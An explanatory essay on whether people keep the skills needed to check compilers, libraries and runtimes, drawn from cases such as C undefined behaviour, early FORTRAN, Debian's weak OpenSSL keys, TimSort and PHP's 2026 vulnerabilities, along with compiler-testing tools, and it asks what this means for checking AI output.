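# Which lower-level human skills must survive for AI outputs to stay checkable

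## What does it take to check what a machine layer does?

Almost all software depends on layers that its programmers did not write and rarely look at. Programmers write *source code*, text that people can read, in a language such as C, Java or Python. A processor cannot run this text, so a program called a *compiler* translates it into *machine code*, a long sequence of numeric instructions that the processor can run. Each instruction does something very small, such as adding two numbers or jumping to another place in the program. Programmers also use *libraries*, ready-made code that they call by name for jobs such as sorting a list or encrypting a message. An *abstraction layer* is any tool or system, such as a compiler or a library, that lets people work without handling the level beneath it.

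A *managed runtime*, such as the Java virtual machine, is software that runs a program and handles matters such as memory for it. Microsoft says that on its .NET platform, the compiler for a language such as C# produces intermediate code, which the runtime turns into machine code when the program runs, while also managing memory and security boundaries. A C program has no such runtime, so the programmer handles most of these matters.

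Because of these layers, few programmers understand the level beneath the code they write. People now delegate whole programs and mathematical proofs to AI systems, and they face the same question that arose with compilers decades ago: how much of the delegated skill must somebody keep to tell whether the result is right?

Checking an output requires a *specification*, a statement of what the output is supposed to do or prove. For a C compiler, the specification is the C standard, which defines the meaning of each construct in the language. A compiler fails its specification when it produces machine code that does not do what the source code prescribes, a fault called *miscompilation*. An output is *checkable* when someone other than its producer can establish, with a practical amount of work, whether it meets its specification. A patient person with a processor manual could in principle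 work through the machine code of a web browser by hand, but it would take too many years to be practical. The *trusted base* of a check is the set of parts of a system that must be correct for the check to mean anything. When someone runs a program and looks at the answer, the trusted base includes the processor, the operating system and the screen.

### A safeguard that disappears

In C, a variable of type `int` holds a whole number with a sign. On most current machines it takes up 32 bits, so its largest possible value is 2,147,483,647. A counter that has reached this value has no room for one more, and a careful programmer might write:

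```c
if (x + 1 > x) {
  x++;
}
```

This code increases x by one only if x + 1 is greater than x. That condition always holds in school arithmetic, but the programmer is thinking of how the processor adds. When an ordinary processor adds one to 2,147,483,647, the result wraps round to −2,147,483,648, which is smaller. The test should therefore be false exactly when the counter is full, and the counter should then stay unchanged.

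The C standard does not guarantee this wrapping for signed numbers. Signed overflow is *undefined behaviour*, the standard's term for an operation on which it imposes no requirements. Finding the rule takes some familiarity with the document. *CC. Undefined Behavior*, a table that the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University compiled from the standard, lists it as item 35 without using the word "overflow": "An exceptional condition occurs during the evaluation of an expression".

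If x is below the maximum, x + 1 is greater than x and the condition is true. If x is at the maximum, the C standard allows any result, including "true". The compiler can therefore treat the condition as always true and delete the test. In *Undefined Behavior in the C Programming Language*, a draft for the committee that maintains the standard, Svoboda presents this test as a common bug and writes that many compilers remove the `if` entirely. The program then increases x every time, even at the maximum, where the programmer wanted to prevent it. When the comparison is in its own function, a good compiler for a 64-bit PC processor reduces the function to two instructions. The first loads the number 1, which is C's "true", and the second returns.

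This freedom makes programs faster. Svoboda gives the example of `(x * 4) / 4`, which in ordinary arithmetic equals x. For unsigned numbers, the standard requires wrapping, so a 32-bit x of 2,000,000,000 comes out as 926,258,176, and the compiler must preserve that result. For signed numbers, it may cancel the multiplication and division and return x without computing either.

So the compiler was allowed to remove the test. GNU, the project behind the widely used compiler GCC, gives nearly the same example in its C manual and adds that nobody can call such an optimisation erroneous, because the result of the overflow was already undefined. GCC's `-fwrapv` option makes signed numbers wrap, so the compiler has to keep the comparison. Java requires wrapping, so the test works there as its author intended. In standard C, the programmer can fix the test by checking that x is less than the maximum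 before increasing it.

The programmer who wrote the faulty test may have made the mistake because they correctly understood how the processor adds. *What Every C Programmer Should Know About Undefined Behavior #1/3* (LLVM Project Blog, 2011), written by developers of another major compiler, says that many experienced programmers mistake C for a "high level assembler", a thin notation for machine instructions. Svoboda likewise warns programmers not to rely on undefined behaviour because they know the underlying platform. To keep the counter from failing, the programmer needed to know what the lower level must provide to the upper one, and under what conditions.

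### Four ways of checking

The most direct way to find out whether the safeguard survived is to read the compiler's output. A tool called a disassembler prints machine code in a notation that gives each instruction a short name. A reader who knows the notation for that processor will see at once that the two-instruction function neither adds nor compares anything. The reader must also know C's rules to judge whether the fault lies with the compiler or the source code. They must also examine the right build because, as Svoboda points out, bugs of this sort often stay hidden at the low optimisation settings that programmers use during development, and debuggers mostly work on those same builds. Reading machine code is easy for a function of two instructions but much harder for a large application, which has many millions.

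Reading the source code more carefully is no replacement for examining the compiler's output. *Understanding Integer Overflow in C/C++* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2012) recounts a case from Google's Native Client, a system for running untrusted code safely. A routine code cleanup introduced an undefined operation into a security check, and the compiler turned the check into an instruction that does nothing. The check still appeared in the source code, and four reviewers missed the problem.

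A tester can check the layer's behaviour without knowing machine code. The tester sets x to 2,147,483,647, runs the program and checks whether the counter moves. This requires knowing which value to try and what should happen. Only one of the 4,294,967,296 possible values of x exposes the fault, so a handful of random inputs will almost certainly miss it. A machine that runs a billion tests a second could try every value in under five seconds. For a function of two such numbers, the same machine would need about 585 years.

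A test can mislead even when it uses the right value. Dietz and colleagues wrote the comparison twice in one short program, once with the maximum as a constant and once in a function that receives the maximum as x. They compiled it with GCC, LLVM and Intel's compiler at `-O2`, a usual setting for optimised builds. With all three, the program printed 0 (false) for the first form and 1 (true) for the second. A tester who typed in the constant would have concluded that the safeguard works. A useful test has to run the code in the form the real program uses, but a tester who doesn't know that a compiler may treat the two forms differently has no reason to insist on that.

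Someone who does not know the right answer can still check a layer against an independent implementation. They can run the same source code through different compilers, or the same compiler at different settings, and look for disagreement. *Finding Unstable Code via Compiler-Driven Differential Testing* (Li and Su, 2023) demonstrates this on a function similar to the counter. The function outputs a stretch of memory, given a starting offset and a length, and contains a guard that rejects the call if the offset plus the length is smaller than the offset. In one example call, the offset is 100 below the maximum and the length is 101. The compiler Clang keeps the guard when it compiles without optimisation, so the program rejects the call. With optimisation, Clang removes the guard, and the program outputs memory it should not access.

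The person running this comparison doesn't need to know machine code, or even what the function is for. They do need inputs that reach the fault and a program that always gives the same output for the same input. Someone must then use C's rules to settle the disagreement, because in this instance both builds conform to the standard and the source code is wrong. Li and Su also note that some undefined operations produce no difference between builds, and that a wrong value inside a program may never reach its output. The experiment by Dietz and colleagues shows that matching results don't rule out a fault. The function form evaluated to true at the maximum with all three separately developed compilers. Comparing them at that setting would not have revealed the lost safeguard, since all three use the same permission in the standard. An unoptimised build would probably have given a different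 result, because compilers usually let signed numbers wrap when aggressive optimisation is off.

The remaining way is to check a proof or a certificate, which is a record, delivered with an output, that a separate program can check to confirm that the output is right. A proof may cover every translation a compiler makes or only one. In *Provably Correct Peephole Optimizations with Alive*, Lopes, Menendez and colleagues built a tool that proves small rewriting rules inside LLVM correct, such as the rule that replaces `(x+1)>x` with "true". The tool turns both sides of a rule into logical formulas and has an automatic solver search for a counterexample. Roughly, the rule passes if, for every input on which the original is defined, the replacement is also defined and gives the same result. In the example, the addition is marked to make signed overflow undefined, so no counterexample exists.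 Without the mark, 2,147,483,647 would be a counterexample.

A person can rely on such a proof without following the solver's steps or trying any inputs, but they have to understand the statement it proves, down to that mark on the addition, and know what the trusted base contains. Here that base includes the solver, the formal description of what LLVM's instructions mean, and some analyses inside the compiler whose results Lopes and colleagues take as given.

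The most rigorous method therefore correctly approves the rewrite that deleted the safeguard, because the proof compares the new code with the rules for the old code. The programmer's wish that a full counter should stay put is not part of what is proved. If somebody had written that wish down as the specification, the same kind of tool could have found a number for which the code violates it. Proof greatly reduces what a person must know about the lower layer, but they must still say what they want from it.

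### Who has to be able to do it

Hardly any programmer could carry out all of these checks, but a group of specialists may still be able to. *Individual competence* is what a typical practitioner can check, while *collective competence* is what at least some reachable group of specialists can check. The two can come to differ greatly.

A variant of the overflow example shows the gap between individual and collective competence. C programmers also tested for overflow on memory addresses, by checking whether an address plus a length was smaller than the address. Some compilers deleted that test too, without a warning. The CERT Coordination Center's *C compilers may silently discard some wraparound checks* (2008) credits Felix von Leitner, who first published GCC's behaviour, and Russ Cox, who noticed it later. The notice dates the public disclosure to April 2006, two years earlier. Individual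 competence was low, and the CERT Coordination Center conceded that there is often no easy way to spot undefined behaviour in a manual audit. Programmers collectively still found the problem, and others got some of the benefit. GCC's developers restricted the optimisation to higher settings and pointed programmers to a warning option that flags it, though with many false alarms.

"Reachable" is the hardest part of the definition to satisfy. The notice lists ten suppliers of compilers and systems. GCC's developers acknowledged the behaviour, and Intel and Sun tested their own compilers and reported that they were not affected. The notice records no statement from the other seven. Those companies may well have employed people who could have answered within an hour, but customers reading the notice got no answer from them. Specialists also make mistakes. Dietz and colleagues found overflows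 in the library that Firefox used to handle untrusted numbers safely.

The same distinction applies to AI systems, whose output is growing beyond what one person can read. *Scalable oversight* methods are meant to let people supervise AI on tasks they could not judge well unaided. For instance, a second model might criticise the first one's answer, or two models might argue opposite sides before a human judge. Experiments have measured how well judges do with such help. For the counter, an AI assistant could disassemble the program, pick the boundary value, compare the output of several compilers and produce a proof. Each step would replace something the human would otherwise need to know. Which of these skills must humans still have? Does every supervisor need them, or is it enough that a few people have them and others can reach those people in time?

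## Did programmers lose the ability to check compilers, libraries and runtimes?

FORTRAN's first users were better placed to check a compiler than almost anyone since, because writing machine code was their job. In *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, Backus (1981) recalls that before 1954 nearly all programmers worked in machine language or in *assembly language*, the short-name notation that a disassembler prints. John Backus led the IBM team that designed FORTRAN, a language for scientific calculation, and built its compiler for the IBM 704 computer. Customers received the compiler in April 1957.

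### Why programmers doubted FORTRAN

Programmers expected the compiler to be wasteful rather than wrong. Earlier "automatic programming" systems had slowed computers down by a factor of five or ten. Much of this waste went unnoticed because the older machines had no built-in instructions for floating-point arithmetic, which handles numbers with fractions. Programs spent most of their time in subroutines that did this arithmetic, so inefficiency elsewhere hardly mattered. The 704 did the arithmetic in hardware, about ten times faster, which would make any remaining waste noticeable. Promoters had also credited earlier systems with almost human understanding, but programmers had found them to be clumsy clerical programs full of exceptions. When Backus and two colleagues presented their plans to customers in late 1954 and early 1955, the listeners were most skeptical of the promise of efficient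 machine code.

Backus's team set out to overcome this doubt. It feared that customers would reject a compiler whose programs ran half as fast as hand-written ones. The compiler therefore had to find shortcuts that a good programmer would use, such as those for working with tables of numbers. In FORTRAN, `A(I,J)` stands for the entry in row I and column J of a table, which the 704 stored column by column. If each column has 100 entries, the simple way to locate an entry includes multiplying J by 100 every time the program needs one. A good programmer would notice when the program was moving along a row and step 100 cells from the previous entry, replacing the multiplication with an addition. The compiler had to work out from the source code when this shortcut was safe. The number of cases it had to distinguish grew exponentially with the number of subscripts, so the team allowed no more than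 three.

The compiler's output startled the programmers who studied it, including the team itself. In *Transcript of Presentation*, a 1978 talk, Backus describes how the machine began to produce fragments of compiled programs in 1956. Sometimes the compiler had transformed the source code so radically that the team thought it had made an error, until they studied the program carefully and realised it was correct. The compiled code contained jumps that matched no statement in the source. A `DO` statement, which repeats a stretch of code, might produce no instructions in one place and many scattered ones in another. The compiler would rearrange a large part of a program to save one instruction.

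Part of the reason was how the team had divided the work. Groups of one to three people each wrote one of the compiler's six sections and agreed with the groups writing adjacent sections on what the sections would pass to each other. For example, the section that handled tables and loops produced code for an imaginary 704 with unlimited index registers, the small stores that hold positions in a table. Later sections estimated how often each part of the program would run, then fitted the code to the real machine's three index registers. Robert Nelson or Irving Ziller could explain the indexing, and Peter Sheridan could explain why an expression had changed beyond recognition. To understand a whole compiled program, a team member had to ask colleagues who had worked on other sections. Backus adds that many of the changes surprised even the people who had written the section that made them.

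Knowledge of one section of the compiler could also leave with the person who wrote it. Sheldon Best, who designed the part that assigned the real index registers, returned to MIT before he had fully debugged it. At the same 1978 conference, Backus was asked how long Best's successors needed to take it over. He replied, in the *Transcript of Question and Answer Section*, that David Sayre and Richard Goldberg "studied and studied and diagrammed the section" and completed its debugging, which took a long time. They could recover what Best had known because they had his code and enough training to follow it.

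Users read the output too. George Ryckman, who supervised computer operations at General Motors' research laboratories when FORTRAN arrived, recalls in *Transcript of Discussant's Remarks* that it was "great sport" to scan the compiled program and either marvel at the compiler or question its sanity. He also remembers many translation errors. Customers reported faults by telegram, letter and telephone, and a coordinator at IBM passed each one to whoever had written that section of the compiler, who then produced correction cards for every site. IBM also gave every site a complete listing of the compiler, four or five inches thick and known as the "Tome", so a patient customer could inspect the compiler as well as its output.

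Others simply ran the compiler. Staff at a Westinghouse laboratory received an unlabelled box of about 2,000 punched cards, guessed that it might be FORTRAN, and tried it on a small test program. The compiler reported a missing comma. After the comma was added, the program printed 28 pages of results, correct except for a few layout errors.

FORTRAN spread quickly. In April 1958, over half of 26 surveyed sites with an IBM 704 used FORTRAN for more than half of their problems. By that autumn it was producing more than half the machine instructions for some 66 of these computers. Backus named economics as the main reason a sceptical profession had accepted it so fast. Programmers cost a computing centre at least as much as the machine, and debugging took up a quarter to a half of the machine's time. Ryckman measured the effort of programming and coding at General Motors and found that FORTRAN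 cut it to between a fifth and a tenth of its previous level.

The saving also changed who programmed. General Motors had 15 to 20 full-time programmers, and it held training classes so that its engineers and scientists could write programs themselves. By the end of 1957, FORTRAN accounted for 40 percent of the load on the laboratory's 704. Some of that was older work that the programmers had converted from assembly language, but more came from the engineers and scientists. The full-time programmers could be deskilled in the strict sense, by becoming rusty at machine code, but the engineers never learned it, and neither have most people who have learned to program since.

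### Who reads machine code now

In Stack Overflow's developer surveys, about 5 percent of respondents in 2024 and about 7 percent in 2025 said they had worked extensively in assembly language during the past year. These figures probably overstate the share who can check a compiler. Anyone who uses the site can answer, including students and hobbyists, and someone who writes assembly for a small controller may never look at what a compiler produces. But the surveys miss people who read machine code in a debugger and never write any.

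In an essay on AI and programming, the publisher Tim O'Reilly estimates more roughly that a few programmers write compilers, thousands write popular libraries and frameworks, and tens of millions write applications. Five percent of 20 million would be a million people. Far fewer must be able to judge whether an optimising compiler has translated a difficult function correctly, perhaps tens of thousands, but that is a guess and no census exists to test it.

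Some groups still read machine code, each for a reason that the software layers above it cannot remove. Compiler engineers read it to see whether an optimisation does what they intended, although automated testing now does most of the checking. Engineers who work on a *kernel*, the core of an operating system, write small parts of it in assembly because C cannot express operations such as switching from one running program to another. When the Linux kernel crashes, its error report includes the bytes of machine code around the failure. Malware analysts read machine code because they rarely have the source code.

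Cryptographers have a less obvious reason to read machine code. An encryption program can give the right answer and still leak its secret key if its running time depends on the key. Careful programmers therefore write source code without branches that depend on secret data, but the C standard does not cover timing, so a compiler may put such a branch back. In 2024 Antoon Purnal showed that the compiler Clang did this, at some settings, with the reference code for Kyber, an encryption method designed to withstand quantum computers. Clang's translation met the C standard, and a reader of the source code would have found nothing wrong. Finding the problem required someone to read the machine code and recognize that the branch was dangerous.

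Makers of safety-critical systems read the machine code their compilers generate because regulators expect them to. The guidelines for aircraft software, DO-178C, are strictest for software whose failure could bring down an aircraft. If a compiler generates machine code for such software that nobody can trace to a statement in the source, like the jumps that puzzled Backus's team in 1956, the developers must verify that code separately.

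All of these people read selectively. A cryptographer may examine one function in an encryption library and never open the rest. Much of the software beneath an application, including libraries and runtimes, is maintained as source code rather than machine code, so checking it takes knowledge of C or Java and of what the code is supposed to do. Three well-documented faults show how well people have checked such code.

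### Debian's predictable keys, 2006 to 2008

OpenSSL is a library that many programs use for encryption, and Debian is a free operating system whose volunteers adapt other people's software for it. Encryption depends on *keys*, secret numbers that are safe only as long as nobody can guess them. To make keys, OpenSSL gathers unpredictable data into a pool and draws random numbers from it. This line mixed new data into the pool:

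```c
MD_Update(&m,buf,j);
```

In the function that adds data to the pool, `buf` holds the unpredictable data. The same line also appeared in the function that returns random numbers, where `buf` is the space for the result, so the line also mixed in whatever that space already contained. This was harmless and the generator did not depend on it, but it triggered warnings from tools such as Valgrind, which look for programs that read memory before anything has been written there. In May 2006 Kurt Roeckx, who maintained the OpenSSL package for Debian, disabled both lines to stop the warnings.

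The change was harmless in the function that hands out numbers, but it shut out nearly all the unpredictable data in the function that fills the pool. The main thing that still varied was the process ID, the number that the operating system gives each running program, which at the time went up to 32,768 on an ordinary Linux system. OpenSSL could therefore make only about 32,768 different keys for a given kind of processor and a given type and length of key. An attacker could generate them all in advance and try each one.

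The altered package entered Debian's development version in September 2006, and Ubuntu, which builds on Debian, adopted it. Debian published its warning about 20 months later, on 13 May 2008, and credited the discovery to Luciano Bello, one of its own developers.

To find the flaw in the source code, a reader had to know what `buf` contains in each of the two functions, but didn't need to know machine code. A tester could also have found it without reading the code, by comparing keys. With 32,768 possible keys, a set from about 215 machines of the same kind would have had at least an even chance of including two that were identical, while a sound generator would practically never produce the same key twice. But each key looked random on its own, so a user who inspected only their own key would not have noticed anything wrong.

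Before making the change, Roeckx asked for advice about the two lines on an OpenSSL mailing list and admitted that he did not know how removing them would affect the generator. An OpenSSL developer replied that he favoured removing them if it helped with debugging. The developer had the knowledge needed to judge the change and saw the relevant lines, but they were presented to him as a question about warnings from a debugging tool.

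After the warning, Debian distributed lists of the weak keys and a small program that compared a user's keys against them. Bello's discovery thus let even administrators who knew nothing about random number generators check a server in seconds. Keys made on an affected system stayed weak after the library was fixed, so their owners had to replace every one.

### Java's sorting routine, 2015

Tim Peters wrote the sorting routine TimSort for Python in 2002, and Java's standard library adopted a version of it in 2011. Java programmers call it whenever they sort a list of objects, usually without knowing its name. In 2015 Stijn de Gouw and colleagues, specialists in formal verification, tried to prove the Java version correct. They got stuck on one step of the proof and found that the step was false.

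TimSort looks for *runs*, stretches of the list already in order, and merges them. It keeps a record of the lengths of the runs waiting to be merged. The intended rule is that each run in the record is longer than the next one, and longer than the next two put together. Under this rule, the lengths grow so fast towards the beginning of the record that even an enormous list needs only a few dozen places. The library's developers therefore reserved a small, fixed number of places.

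Suppose the record contains runs of 120, 80, 25 and 20. The rule holds, since 120 is more than 80 + 25 and 80 is more than 25 + 20. Then a run of 30 arrives. Since 25 is less than 20 + 30, the routine merges the 25 and the 20, which leaves 120, 80, 45 and 30. It checks the end of the record again and stops, because 80 is more than 45 + 30 and 45 is more than 30. But the rule now fails one place further back, where the routine didn't check, because 120 is less than 80 + 45.

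One such failure does no damage. In a list with a specially constructed order, these failures accumulate until the record needs more places than the code reserves, and the program stops with an error. The example that de Gouw and colleagues built for Java had 67,108,864 elements. Ordinary testing would have been very unlikely to find this error, because the list must be very long and very unusual.

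Java's maintainers had already seen this kind of error in 2013, when somebody reported that it had crashed the sorting routine. They fixed the reported crash by enlarging the record for medium-sized lists, but did not ask why the record had overflowed when the rule should have made that impossible.

De Gouw and colleagues proposed that the routine check one place further back, and used a verification tool called KeY to prove that the corrected version could not fail in this way. Python's maintainers adopted the extra check, although no computer of the time had enough memory to trigger the fault in Python. Java's maintainers instead enlarged the record again. In 2018, while studying how fast TimSort runs, Nicolas Auger and colleagues showed that the enlarged record was still too small in the worst case. Java then adopted the extra check too.

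FORTRAN's first users could read every instruction, but they could not prove that a program would behave properly on all possible inputs. De Gouw's group used a different skill and never had to look at machine code. It needed a precise statement of the rule, a tool that prevented skipped steps, and people who took a failed proof as information about the program rather than about their own shortcomings.

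### PHP, October 2026

Websites written in the language PHP run inside an engine, written mostly in C, that handles memory and errors for them. On 21 October 2026 the PHP project released urgent fixes for two faults in that engine. The PHP Foundation, a nonprofit that pays some of PHP's developers, describes both faults in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026).

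One fault could occur when a request to a website reached its memory limit at the wrong moment. The engine could leave half-prepared data behind and later treat it as complete. The other arose when a fatal error left the engine referring to memory that had belonged to an earlier request. Under the right conditions, either fault could let an attacker run their own code on the server. Almost every request passes through these parts of the engine, so an application's author could do little about either fault in their own code.

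It is less certain how long the danger existed. TWiT.tv's *Major PHP Vulnerability* (2026), an AI-generated podcast summary reviewed by a person, reports that default installations had been vulnerable since 2012 and that about 70 percent of websites use PHP. The general idea was older. *A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities* (2026), by Calif, one of the security firms that reported the faults, describes how in 2004 the researcher Stefan Esser found the first vulnerability connected with PHP's memory limit. Esser considered it so serious that he kept his demonstration private, and two commercial firms later built their own.

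Twenty years later, in 2024, the security company Quarkslab carried out PHP's first external audit in years. While repairing one of the problems Quarkslab had reported, a PHP core developer noticed new signs of the memory-limit fault. The security team thought an attacker might be able to exploit it but found no concrete way to do so, and other problems had clearer effects. The team drafted several repairs, but each would break existing programs, open a new way to overload a server, or require changes to many extensions that outsiders maintained.

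The team needed consensus to make decisions and could not reach it. Few developers knew the engine well enough to do the work, and those few had many other duties, so the repair stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation calls the delay a structural failure. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, writes that officials took no action. That is unfair to the people who drafted the repairs, though users got nothing from that work.

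The pressure to finish the repair came from outside. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) announced a programme that combines AI-assisted vulnerability searches with human expert review. PHP joined, and Calif began an audit under the programme on 30 July. On 11 August a Calif researcher reported that the root cause of the 2024 problem also allowed an attacker to run code on a server. OpenAI independently reported that cause the same day, and the security company Wiz reported another route of attack on 24 August. From 11 August the repair was the top priority for everyone at the Foundation who worked on security.

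Sabin (2026), in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, called the finding one of the most consequential security discoveries by AI so far. AI deserves much of the credit, but a person had noticed the fault two years earlier without AI. The audits proved that it was dangerous, which settled an argument about priorities that the experts had been unable to resolve themselves. Using AI did not guarantee that the full impact would be recognized. Earlier in 2026 the Foundation had helped scan PHP with Anthropic's model Claude Mythos, yet it credits the later reports from Calif, OpenAI and Wiz with making that impact clear.

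The searches also created work that only people who knew the engine could do. Daubois (2026) explains in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that no report gets a verdict until a team member has read it and tried to reproduce it. Between 1 July and mid-October, the team published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 other reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. AI helps sort the reports, but the Foundation says a person makes every decision and works on every patch.

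### When the specialists were not looking

These cases suggest that the profession kept the ability to check its lower layers. In each case, somebody eventually understood the fault well enough to explain it, and nobody had to rediscover a lost skill. This is only partly reassuring, because people with relevant knowledge had encountered part of each fault about two years before it was fully explained or repaired. An OpenSSL developer answered Roeckx's question in May 2006. Java's maintainers treated the crash in 2013. PHP's core developer noticed the warning signs in 2024.

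| Fault | Earlier sign | What happened then | What finally exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debian's OpenSSL | A maintainer asked about the two lines (2006) | A developer treated it as a debugging matter | A Debian developer found that the numbers were predictable (2008) |
| Java's sorting routine | A crash report (2013) | Maintainers enlarged the record | An attempted formal proof failed (2015) |
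| PHP's memory limit | A core developer noticed signs (2024) | The team could not agree on a repair | AI-assisted audits demonstrated an attack (2026) |

More people with the same training would have helped more in some of the three cases than in others. The OpenSSL developer would probably have recognised the danger just by seeing the complete change, with the function around each line. Java's maintainers had an easy remedy and an explanation that fitted the crash, so they would have needed a reason to keep investigating. PHP's team knew something was wrong but lacked a way to reach a decision and enough experts with free time, so the number of specialists did matter there. If only five people in a profession understand a layer, the profession has kept the skill in a much weaker sense than if five thousand do.

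Widespread use may also discourage people from looking for faults. *Hack the Elephant One Bite at a Time*, from PT SWARM, a security research group that found other memory faults in PHP, observes that people rarely think of PHP's core as a target for attackers and focus on frameworks and third-party libraries instead. Millions of daily users will quickly run into any fault that ordinary use can trigger, so some trust in a widely used component is reasonable. But wide use is very little evidence against faults that ordinary use rarely triggers or reveals. Debian's keys worked normally, hardly anyone sorts 67 million items in a peculiar order, and a request seldom runs out of memory at exactly the wrong instant. Someone has to look for such faults or follow up on a small oddity, like the engineer who discovered the xz backdoor in 2024 while investigating slow logins.

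Specialists who do look can still get the repair wrong. Java's second enlargement of the record was too small, and a study of something else revealed this three years later. In November 2026, PHP released fixes for seven more critical vulnerabilities, one of them left over from an incomplete repair of the October faults (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). The people involved had worked through weekends on that repair, with outside help.

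Judging the profession by its known faults is also difficult because these include only the faults somebody was able to find. If a skill had disappeared completely, the faults that only it could reveal would remain in the software, unknown. For the same reason, a long period with few reported faults is weak evidence of health. Before August 2026, anyone who judged PHP's memory limit by publicly demonstrated attacks would have found little to worry about since Esser's day.

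## How are compilers checked when almost nobody reads their output?

GCC and LLVM each come with a large suite of fixed test programs. Developers run the suite when they change the compiler and add a test when they fix a bug, so old bugs rarely return unnoticed. The suites are less likely to catch bugs caused by combinations of language features that nobody thought to try. Users don't reliably catch these bugs either. Sun, Le and colleagues (2016), in *Toward Understanding Compiler Bugs in GCC and LLVM*, observe that a programmer whose application misbehaves usually suspects their own code first and may take a long time to suspect the compiler.

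Researchers have therefore built tools that search for miscompilations. A person still has to interpret what the tools find, but rarely has to read a whole program's machine code.

### Random programs

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes three years of testing with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. Each program takes no input and ends by printing a checksum, a single number calculated from the values of its variables. A script compiles the program with several compilers, runs every version and compares the checksums. If one compiler's version prints a different number from all the others, that compiler is probably at fault.

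The random programs must obey C's rules. The 1999 standard has 191 kinds of undefined behaviour. In 52 other situations, such as choosing the order to evaluate a function's arguments, it allows the compiler several options. If a program depends on any of these, correct compilers can produce different results. Csmith therefore analyses each new piece of code and discards any that might, for example, follow a pointer to a variable that no longer exists. It also wraps arithmetic in small functions that guard against overflow. But a generator that avoids every risk writes dull programs that expose few faults, so the team tuned 80 probabilities by hand until the programs had a balanced mix of loops, records, pointers and arithmetic.

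Some of the faults were startlingly simple:

```c
signed char x = 1;
unsigned char y = 255;
return x > y;
```

This code should return 0, which means "false" in C, because 1 is less than 255. The version of GCC that shipped with Ubuntu 8.04.1 compiled it to return 1 at every optimisation setting.

Yang and colleagues tested eleven compilers, five of them commercial, and reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently miscompiled others. Programmers often turn the optimiser off as a precaution, but 11 of the miscompilation bugs in GCC and LLVM appeared even with it off.

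The voting worked well. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer. The three compilers that removed the overflow test on a full counter agreed, but all three were following the standard. Csmith can find compilers that break the standard, but it will never detect the deletion of a safeguard that the standard allows a compiler to delete, because it keeps undefined behaviour out of its programs.

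The experiments also cast doubt on a common measure of testing, the share of a program's code that the tests execute. When the team added random programs to the existing test suites for GCC and LLVM, that share barely rose, but the random programs exposed bugs that the suites had missed. This can happen because a line of code that works in one combination may fail in another.

Testers using Csmith had reported 481 compiler bugs by November 2013, about 120 of them miscompilations, according to *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs* (2019). Most of the others were crashes, which do less harm because the programmer notices them at once.

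### Deleting code that never runs

Csmith's method needs a second compiler, or at least a second setting, to compare with. *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs* (Le, Afshari and Su, 2014) showed how to test a single compiler by changing the test program instead.

The tool Orion runs an ordinary program on a chosen set of inputs and records which lines execute. It then deletes some of the lines that didn't. Because the deleted lines never ran, the shortened program must give the same outputs as the original on those inputs, though it may differ on others. If the compiled versions give different outputs on any of the chosen inputs, the compiler has a bug.

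Deleting unused code can expose a compiler bug. The compiler has to analyse all the code because any input might arrive, so a deletion can change which optimisations apply. One program in GCC's test suite passed small records to a function, which checked ten values and stopped the program if any was wrong. Every compiler handled it correctly. Orion deleted five of the ten stop commands, none of which had ever run. That made the function short enough for Clang, LLVM's C compiler, to copy it into the place that called it, where two optimisations conflicted. One handled a three-byte record with a single four-byte read. The other treated this read as undefined behaviour because it went past the end of the record, and removed instructions needed to fill the record in. The developer who repaired the fault called its cause "very, very concerning".

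Another variant led GCC to create an overflow that the programmer had not written. The program contained the expression `2147483647 - b` inside a loop that never ran. GCC moved the subtraction out to a loop that did run, where `b` eventually reached −1 and the subtraction overflowed. Another part of GCC then treated the overflow as if it were undefined behaviour in the source code, and the compiled program ran forever instead of stopping immediately.

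In eleven months, Le and colleagues found 147 confirmed bugs in GCC and LLVM. Most were miscompilations, a much higher proportion than among the bugs Csmith had found. Developers had already fixed more than 100 of the 147.

### Proving one compilation at a time

A test run follows only one path through a program, while *translation validation* covers every possible input to one piece of code that the compiler has just translated. It does not prove the whole compiler correct, which *Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes as impractical for LLVM, which then had about 2.6 million lines of C++.

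LLVM turns source code into an *intermediate representation*, a notation between source code and machine code. Its optimiser rewrites the code in this notation, and a *backend* turns the result into machine code. Alive2 works like Alive, which proved single rewriting rules correct, but compares whole functions before and after optimisation. The Z3 solver looks for an input on which the optimised function could do something the original could not. If it finds one, the developer receives that input as a counterexample.

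The two versions need not be equivalent. Lopes and Regehr explain in *Alive2 Part 1* that compilers often change the meaning of code in ways the rules allow. If the old version permits several results, the new one may produce any one of them, but it may not add another. This relation is called *refinement*.

One bug that Alive2 exposed involved the sum of four 8-bit numbers, a + b + c + d. A signed 8-bit number runs from −128 to 127, and the code carried a mark that made overflow undefined. To save instructions, LLVM regrouped the sum as (a + c) + (b + d) and kept the mark. If the numbers are 100, −100, 100 and −100, the original order gives 0, then 100, then 0, and never overflows. The new order starts with 100 + 100, which overflows. A processor that wraps would still arrive at 0, so a test might well pass, but later optimisations could treat a valid sum as undefined. The developers fixed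 the bug by removing the mark from the regrouped version.

Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on about 36,000 small functions from LLVM's own test suite and reported 47 miscompilation bugs. LLVM passed those tests nearly all the time, but the tests compared its output with text a developer had written in advance, so a developer who misunderstood a rule could build that mistake into the test.

LLVM's manual left some rules unclear. For example, LLVM has an instruction that chooses between two values, and the manual did not settle what happens when one of them is undefined. Lopes and colleagues counted at least five possible meanings and found that different parts of the compiler used different ones, which caused miscompilations. No solver could decide which meaning was right, so the researchers had to explain the options to LLVM's developers, help them agree on one, and then correct the manual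 and the code. Their work led to eight changes to the manual.

Alive2 also misses some bugs. It examines only a limited number of rounds of each loop, and it caught 29 of 36 known bugs chosen at random. When Lopes and colleagues tried it on SQLite, a widely used database program, the optimiser had changed about 12,200 functions in ways worth checking. Alive2 proved about 19 percent of these changes correct and found 38 violations. Most of the rest used features it did not support or took too long to check. Alive2's results also depend on its solver, Z3, in which the team found six faults that could have produced wrong answers.

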